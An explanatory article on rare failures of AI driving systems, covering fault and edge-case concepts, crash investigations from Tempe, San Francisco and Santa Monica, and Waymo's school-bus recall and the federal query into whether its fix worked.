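# Rare Failures of AI Driving and Guidance Systems, and How Safety Assurance Deals with Them

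## Faults, edge cases and how an automated vehicle drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human driver watching the road. Robotaxi companies run such systems on public streets in several American cities. Many private cars have driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. Aircraft, trains and ships also have automatic guidance, but most evidence about AI that controls vehicles comes from cars.

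Automated vehicles complete nearly all their trips without incident. When they fail, the cause is usually a rare fault in a component or program, or a rare situation that nobody prepared the vehicle for. Such causes are hard to foresee, reproduce in a test or count, and much safety engineering exists to deal with these difficulties. To understand that work, readers need a basic idea of how the vehicle drives and a few terms for what goes wrong.

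### From sensors to steering

When a car waits at a junction to turn left across an oncoming lane, the classical design handles the turn with a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this chain stage by stage.

Automated driving starts with sensing. Software matches raw readings from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), wheel sensors and satellite positioning against a stored map to work out where the car is. The sensors have different strengths. Waymo, the robotaxi operator that began as Google's self-driving project, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed, even through heavy rain, fog or dust.

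Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, such as an oncoming car 60 metres away at 30 mph and a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Prediction extends each object's path a few seconds into the future. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, the oncoming car will reach the junction in about 4.5 seconds. Planning then selects a path and speed for the automated vehicle. If the turn takes 5 seconds and the planner requires a 1-second margin, the vehicle needs a gap of 6 seconds, so the plan is to wait. Control translates the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes (here, hold the brake), and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

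Engineers like this arrangement because they can debug or replace one module at a time, but the connections between modules are its weak points. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with planning, and that the planner may work from a delayed or simplified summary of what the sensors recorded. If the object list has no field for "front wheels starting to turn", that clue about the oncoming car never reaches the planner, even if the camera recorded it clearly.

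End-to-end learning is a response to that problem. Developers train the whole chain as one system that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, or a path to follow. Training uses the error in the final output to correct every layer, back to the raw input, so the intermediate stages adapt to the whole driving task. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. The system first learns to imitate human drivers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, then trains it on situations that are too rare in the human recordings, many of them simulated. By their account, Tesla switched to end-to-end learning in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network.

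The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely, though. Many systems called end-to-end still contain recognisable parts such as object lists, maps and forecasts. Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because training couples those parts to the final plan. Waymo's system is one example. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals run through the whole driving model, but the model also produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each path it proposes. Understanding AI reaches the conclusion stated in the title of its article, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

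Companies still disagree about how far to trust a learned system without explicit intermediate results and without an independent check. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. This finding comes from Waymo's own trials, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Nebot and Berrio Perez are much more positive about end-to-end systems and interpret the early operational evidence as a sign that these systems cope with the variety of rare situations on real roads.

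The design of a driving system affects how easily engineers can investigate its failures. After a near miss with a modular car, an engineer can look up the speed that the perception module estimated for the oncoming vehicle, but a pure end-to-end network may not contain such an estimate in readable form.

### Who watches the road

Either an ADS or a driver-assistance system could make that left turn. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, steers, brakes, chooses lanes and handles junctions all the way to the destination, while the driver monitors it continuously and stays responsible. A passenger might notice no difference from a robotaxi, but the driver has to catch the software's mistakes, for example by braking if it starts the turn too early. An ADS has to detect the problem itself and, if it cannot continue safely, reach a minimal risk condition, meaning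 a stable stopped state.

The industry's scale of automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance is Levels 1 and 2, and robotaxis are Level 4. The marketing term "L2++" refers to supervised systems that do nearly all the driving, but it doesn't change who is responsible.

Waymo argues that a supervised system does not simply develop into a driverless one, because human supervisors may compensate for the software in situations that would otherwise expose its weaknesses. Waymo's business depends on this distinction, so it has an obvious interest in making the argument. Still, its point about evidence seems right, since data from supervised driving reflect the combined performance of the software and an alert human, and separating their contributions takes further work.

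An ADS is designed to drive within an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it should handle. ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, a glossary from an automotive standards body, defines the ODD more briefly as the complete range of space where the system should operate. In Austin, Waymo began inside a mapped boundary and widened it as operating data confirmed the vehicles' performance in local traffic. An ODD limits the conditions a vehicle is exposed to, but it cannot list everything the vehicle may encounter within them. For example, an ODD limited to city streets, speeds up to 45 mph and no snow excludes blizzards but not a mattress sliding off a roof rack.

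### When something breaks, and when nothing does

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. A fault is a defect in hardware, software or data, such as a cracked solder joint, a coding mistake or a batch of mislabelled training images. An error is the wrong value or state that the fault produces inside the running system. A failure occurs when the system's outward behaviour departs from what it should do. These terms apply at each level of a system, so the failure of a radar is a fault in the vehicle as a whole.

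Suppose the fault in the left-turn example is a wrong constant in a software update, which scales the speed of approaching vehicles down by a third. The resulting error is that the object list records the oncoming car at 20 mph when it is doing 30. At 20 mph the car would need 6.7 seconds to arrive, more than the 6 that the planner requires, so the vehicle pulls out. This is the failure, because the real gap is 4.5 seconds and the turn takes 5. Whether a crash follows depends on whether the other driver brakes in time.

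This fault is present on every mile but seldom shows. The wrong constant makes every estimated arrival time 50% too long. A car less than 4 seconds away still comes out under the 6-second threshold, so the vehicle correctly waits. A car more than 6 seconds away is no obstacle, with or without the fault. The fault changes the decision only when a car is between 4 and 6 seconds away, and it puts the two vehicles in the same place only when that car is less than 5 seconds away. Testing on a route with light traffic could miss the defect for weeks. Redundancy can also prevent a collision, because a lidar estimate of the same car's speed might contradict the radar, or a checking layer might reject the path.

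Harm can also occur when every part works as built. For example, the same vehicle might be waiting at the same junction, now with no defect, while a tall truck opposite waits to make its own left turn. A motorcycle is approaching in the through lane, hidden behind the truck. The vehicle's specification requires it to yield to any oncoming vehicle it detects, but doesn't cover space that the sensors cannot see. The object list shows a clear lane, as designed, and the vehicle turns.

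Such cases fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and leaves faults to ISO 26262. A functional insufficiency is a limitation that makes a system inadequate for some situation even though it works as built. It may lie in the specification, as with the hidden motorcycle, or in the system's performance. A triggering condition is the circumstance on the road that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, in this case a truck that hides a motorcycle at the wrong moment.

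*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an example of a performance insufficiency, a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The limit has no effect on a straight road, but if there is a slower vehicle ahead on a curve, the car brakes too late and hits it from behind. The trigger is often a combination of factors. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which deals with AI components, the triggering condition for a missed obstacle includes the obstacle and anything else that helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an odd appearance.

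*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds the standard's definitions circular. Hazardous behaviour is defined as what functional insufficiencies cause when a triggering condition activates them, but the definitions of "functional insufficiency" and "triggering condition" already rely on hazardous behaviour. Learned components also blur the distinction between insufficiencies and faults. Mislabelled images of motorcycles in the training data are a defect and therefore a fault, while images that nobody collected leave an insufficiency, yet the two could look identical on the road.

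### What counts as an edge case

In general engineering, an edge case is a problem that occurs when a value is at its maximum or minimum, or when a situation is on the boundary between two behaviours. An oncoming car at 120 mph would be an example. Engineers often call it a corner case when two or more extreme values coincide.

People who work on automated vehicles more often use "edge case" to mean a rare event. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset for testing end-to-end driving, follows this usage. Its 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, were picked for scenarios that occur with a frequency below 0.03 per cent. Anyone with enough recordings could estimate this frequency, because it measures how often the scenarios occur in the world.

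Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines edge cases differently in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). He includes anything that is under-represented in the training data or missing from it, however common it is on the road. High-visibility vests are common, for example, but a developer whose cars avoided road works while collecting data will have few examples of them. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones.

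Under this definition, an edge case need not be extreme either. Koopman imagines training data in two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A flooded or frozen road lies far outside both clusters, but an ordinary road still damp after rain lies between them. A learned system might arbitrarily treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet.

An edge case can also consist entirely of familiar things. Koopman's example uses a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set will include. If the sign is on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The objects are nearly the same, but the right behaviour is very different. The person's clothing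 or traffic cones may help to tell the cases apart, though the cones could be out of sight round the corner. Many rare events and combinations like this together form what statisticians call a heavy tail.

Koopman's definition helps safety work because developers can no longer excuse a failure by calling the situation rare. It also ties the term to a particular system, so one company's edge case may be routine for another. He also holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows by definition that it met an edge case. That seems too broad. The vehicle whose radar cannot see round a bend would brake late after any amount of training, because the information never reaches the software. Koopman expects objections and attributes them to doubts about whether better training is possible, which is true of some objections but does not answer the one raised by the radar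 example. A narrower claim holds up well: a gap in the training data is one common source of functional insufficiency, and the situation that falls into the gap is the triggering condition.

### The human death rate as a yardstick

Engineers and regulators usually judge whether a failure is rare enough by comparing its rate with the death rate on ordinary roads. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the number of deaths in 2025 at 36,640. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one for every 91 million miles.

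Engineers usually state the reliability of components per hour, so a conversion is useful. It needs an assumed speed, here 30 mph:

1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 miles × 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

That is one death in about 3 million hours, or about 345 years of nonstop driving. At 60 mph the hourly death rate would double even if the risk per mile stayed the same, so two hourly rates are comparable only if they assume the same speed.

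The figure is an average over all roads, drivers and weather, including rural highways and drunk drivers, while an ADS that stays on city streets faces a different mix. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The count includes pedestrians and others outside the vehicle, and anyone who dies within 30 days of the crash, so a crash that kills three people adds three deaths. The rate also varied over the year, from 1.05 in each of the first two quarters of 2025 to 1.15 in each of the last two. NHTSA's early estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). That is lower than a year earlier, but it leaves out the second half of the year, when the 2025 rate was higher. The figure for all of 2025 is therefore the better baseline, though NHTSA expects to revise it slightly.

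## What crash investigations show

An automated vehicle records its sensor data, the objects it detects and its planned path, so after a crash investigators can often work out what the software was computing from one fraction of a second to the next. This is the most detailed kind of evidence about rare failures. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts many of these investigations. It is an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of transport accidents and leaves legal blame to the courts. Companies also commission investigations.

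### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with an ADS that Uber was still developing, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

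The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and doing 44 mph. The road was dry and had street lighting. The system tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
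| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its type. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Objects of the type "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

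The woman was walking steadily across the road, and a second or two of her positions would have been enough to show it. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It then relied on goals meant for things that travel along a road, so it kept predicting that she would be in the next lane. Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian might not have helped immediately, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

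At 1.5 seconds the software classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the software registered an emergency.

Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they made the software wait one second whenever it detected an emergency. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software didn't alert her. If the danger persisted, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

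The wait used up most of the remaining 1.2 seconds. The limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s², so the car could hardly have reached its permitted maximum even without the wait. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber later removed the wait and raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which shortens the 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 versions of the woman's movement. The simulated car missed her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the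 result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a similar test on a closed course with a crash dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

The ADS recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Under ISO 21448, the software's failure to provide for people crossing away from a crosswalk was a functional insufficiency, and the woman's crossing was the triggering condition. The wait, the braking limits and the disabled Volvo system were design choices, and Uber had a reason for each. The situation was an edge case only in Koopman's sense. Test operators met such pedestrians often enough for Uber to cover them in training, but the designers had left them out of the software's list of pedestrian goals.

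All these choices relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. About five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras facing the operators.

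The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The timeline shows that Uber had removed or weakened several other safeguards before it came to depend on the operator's attention, so classifying the crash as human error, based on the probable cause alone, would be too narrow.

### When a driver is the safeguard

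The Tempe operator was a trained employee, but owners of cars with driver assistance do much the same supervising job without that training. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when a truck turned across the highway. The car drove into the side of the trailer, killing its driver. Autopilot's designers had not built it to recognise a truck crossing its path, so it did not brake, and neither did the driver. As in Tempe, a triggering condition exposed a functional insufficiency and the human backup did not intervene.

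The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Williston crash included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation, and it reached the same finding about a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California. The agency calls the underlying problem automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. Research in control rooms, aviation and shipping has found the same tendency, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

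The reliability of the software alone therefore does not determine how safe driver assistance is. To take invented numbers, suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. If an update reduces the software's mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 out of 100, one mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles. Real drivers may not relax that much.

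After Williston, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention and to warn drivers who are not. Most replied with plans to do so. After Tempe, Uber adopted a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and went back to two-person crews.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators.

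The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at about 9:30 p.m. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which was travelling at about 18 mph. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It began to brake only in the last quarter of a second and was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

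The software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until the Nissan hit her, and by then their predicted paths indicated a collision. But the planner only checked whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other or where the pedestrian might go if they did. Exponent lists this omission as a contributing factor.

Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. It allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and 2.9 seconds passed between the Nissan's collision and the Cruise car's. But Exponent also calculates that the Cruise car could have avoided contact by calling for full braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds would have started to brake with 0.9 seconds left, perhaps just in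 time, while one who took 2.5 seconds would have been too late. Software would have had about 2 seconds after the Nissan's collision to call for full braking and still avoid contact, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the collision in the next lane.

The events after the impact are clearer. The car stopped within 1.8 seconds and set off again almost immediately. Its collision detector worked out the point of contact from the tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supplied those positions had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and it stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a hit on the side of the car, although the pedestrian was in front of it.

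The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but the software took this for a side collision, which called for pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane. However, the stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the car's position and drove on to find a better one. The car reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The automated driving system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software interpreted as a malfunction.

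Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The wrong label in the map was still a data fault. The misjudged impact looks more like a functional insufficiency, since the detector worked as designed but the design could not handle a person lying mostly out of the lidars' view. The pull-over, a safety feature meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic, caused further harm because the software's estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong.

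On this part of the crash, Exponent's comparison with a human driver goes against Cruise, because an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Remote assistance contractors were in contact with the car, and one of them could "see and hear bumps" as it moved, according to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel saw but could not verify. Cruise does not appear to have spoken to these contractors until weeks later.

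Exponent was paid by Cruise and relied on information from the company. Its deadline kept it from assessing every relevant part of the software, and it did not review Cruise's overall safety culture. Stanford CIS (2024) pointed out that the public version of the report is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the findings that embarrass it, such as the bad map label and the comparison after the impact, are easier to trust. The claim that the first impact was probably unavoidable favors Cruise, so it needs more scrutiny.

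Outside investigators also depend on companies to tell them what happened. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise meant to disclose it by playing a video, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

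### Santa Monica, January 2026

The sequence in Santa Monica was much shorter. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and an empty Waymo robotaxi struck her. She reported minor injuries. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that the car had just let a passenger out in front of the school and turned left into the street where the girl was crossing.

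Waymo emphasizes the car's braking. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* cites the company's statement that the car was going about 17 mph when the girl crossed in front of it, and McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) gives the speed at impact as less than 6 mph. Waymo says its model predicts that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the model is sound, the car's quick reaction probably spared the girl a worse injury.

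This comparison takes the approach speed as given. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation, which could lead to a recall, into whether the car showed appropriate caution in the first place. The car was within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

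A rough calculation shows how much a small difference in speed could matter. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre, and between 17 mph and 6 mph it falls by:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car that starts at 15 mph has a squared speed of only 15² = 225 to lose, so it would have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance and it had reacted and braked in the same way. So the car in the crash may well have outperformed an attentive human from the moment she appeared and still have been going too fast for the street.

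Santa Monica Next argues that the car was probably over the legal limit just before the crash, because school zones have a 15 mph limit. That depends on exactly where the reduced limit applied, and a difference of a few dozen feet could change the answer. NHTSA says its investigation will cover whether the car kept to posted limits, but even a legal speed can be too fast when parked vehicles hide the kerb. Parked vehicles hide the kerb on most city streets, however, and a robotaxi that crept past all of them would obstruct traffic. In this case, the car had further reasons for caution, because of the time of day, the crossing guard and the fact that it had just dropped someone off at the school.

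If investigators decide that the car should have approached more slowly, the shortcoming will lie in its intended behaviour, like the missing rule about hidden space in the example of the motorcycle behind the truck. Any change would then apply to many other cars too, since NHTSA estimates that 3,067 vehicles use the same generation of Waymo's system.

The regulator is also examining what the car did after the impact, an obvious question after the San Francisco crash. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The NTSB released preliminary findings in March 2026 but had not determined a probable cause by early September.

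### Mechanism, frequency and hindsight

Detailed reconstruction is good at showing how a system failed. The Tempe timeline showed that the sensors detected the woman in time but the software discarded the useful part of what they recorded. Without it, an engineer might have blamed poor sensors. Knowing how the system failed also gives engineers something specific to change. Uber altered its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the software reclassifies it, and to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the company simulated the crash with the new version, the car began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

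Uber's engineers already knew which crash the software had to handle, so that result is weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar situation. Some fixes also have drawbacks that replaying one crash cannot reveal. Uber had introduced the one-second wait to prevent false alarms. It reported no increase in them after removing the wait, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. The original crash happened at a higher speed, where needless hard braking is more dangerous.

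Investigations cannot establish how often a failure happens, because that requires records of all the driving, including the uneventful miles. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, or roughly 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is about 160 times the national rate. But this route and end point were chosen because of the crash. Adding the company's other routes would lower the figure, and ending the count a day earlier would make it zero. The timeline of one crash also doesn't show how many times the software had mislabelled a crossing pedestrian who then got safely across.

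Fully investigated cases are also an unusual selection. Investigators choose them because somebody died, a child was hurt or the technology is new. If a supervising driver brakes in time, there is usually nothing to investigate, so case files on driver assistance include drivers' lapses but hardly any of their successes.

Hindsight is also a problem, because people who know how a sequence of events ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and investigators write their reports knowing the ending. The conditions in the Tempe crash each seem ordinary: a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place, a classifier error, an operator looking at her phone. But ordinary conditions can be very rare in combination. If a crash needs four independent conditions and each is present on one trip in 100, all four coincide on one trip in 100 million. Many other combinations are about as likely, and engineers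 cannot tell in advance which of them will occur.

The records from before the Tempe crash contained no specific warning of it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle ran into the test car. No test car hit a pedestrian in any of them. No pedestrian had been killed or injured in the previous ten years on the stretch of road where the Tempe crash happened.

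A fair judgment of what Uber should have foreseen depends on what it knew at the time. Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators for this. It also knew that operators used their phones, because occasional checks had caught 18 of them in less than a year. Nobody could have predicted the exact order in which the software would reclassify a woman with a bicycle, but Uber could have checked on its operators more often without predicting it. The same applies to the Cruise crash in San Francisco. Cruise's engineers could hardly have listed the case of another driver throwing a pedestrian into the car's path from the next lane, but they could have asked what the car should do after any collision if it has lost track of the person it hit.

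## What recall filings show

Recall filings are better evidence than crash investigations of how a single failure repeats across a fleet, because a crash investigation follows one event in detail. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report. The report describes the defect, how many vehicles have it, how it was discovered and what the company is doing about it.

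The word "recall" dates from the time when owners took a car back to a dealer, who replaced a part. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and updates their software itself, so it has no dealers or owners to notify, and it has sometimes finished the repair before filing the recall. Its recalls also differ in the share of recalled vehicles that have the defect, which manufacturers report on the form. That share might be 2 per cent for a bad batch of brake hoses, but it is 100 per cent in Waymo's filings on school buses, freeway construction zones and flooded roads, because every recalled car had the same shortcoming.

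### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal inquiry in October, describes the manoeuvre. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then passed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove down the bus's left side, past the stop arm.

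Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The ADS already had features that stopped it from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

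Engineers call this a regression, a change to a program that breaks something that used to work. Neither part looks dangerous on its own. Making room for a bus is sensible, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average than the old one. The problem arose from how the rest of the software used a prediction, so engineers could have missed it if they had checked the predictions only against recordings of how other road users moved.

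Ordinary test driving could easily have missed it too. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, when its vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, and finished replacing it on 17 November. That makes nine weeks and about 18 million miles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November:

18,000,000 miles ÷ 12 citations = 1,500,000 miles per citation

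A test fleet that drove the new release for 100,000 miles would have had about a 1 in 15 chance of getting a ticket. The police do not see every violation, so violations must have been more common than tickets. Staged encounters with a stopped school bus would have been a much better test, as long as someone thought to repeat them after a change to the prediction software.

The regression also limits what past mileage can show. NHTSA noted in October that Waymo's ADS had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and judged from that mileage that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. But if Waymo is right that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, the miles before it are no evidence about this fault, because they were driven with software that did not have it.

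Waymo reacted fairly quickly after its engineers noticed in October that cars were passing stopped buses more often. They traced the cause, and on 30 October an internal committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company announced the recall on 5 December, said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

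### What happened after the fix

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, including one on 12 January 2026, in which a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, and another two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

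On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* adds that the company favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

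NHTSA's reason doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly nine months of school followed before the query opened. Suppose that NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, that the cars met equally many school buses in each school month, and that the faulty release produced 10 incidents a month. There would be 20 incidents before the fix. A fix that prevented three quarters of them would leave 2.5 a month, or about 22 over the nine months. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, even though it had removed most of the danger. Growth in the fleet would further increase the share that came after the fix.

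Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with real figures. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's notice, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential.

Waymo's own figure is no stronger, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and the authorities pursue it. The first event that Waymo traced to the August release did not lead to a citation. Many of the months since March also fell in the school holidays.

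The later incidents may also have other causes. Waymo's recall covered cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then set off too early because of the rule about priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions sent to Waymo a week before the company filed the recall, covered a wider set of cases. It included any case in which a car passed a bus that was preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so or just finishing, or that had its stop arm out for any reason. An error by a remote assistant can also lead a car to pass a bus in this way, and changing the rule about priority vehicles would not prevent that. The correction may therefore have fixed the original fault while cars passed buses for other reasons. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes, and until it does, a failed fix is a plausible explanation but not the only one.

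### Freeway construction zones

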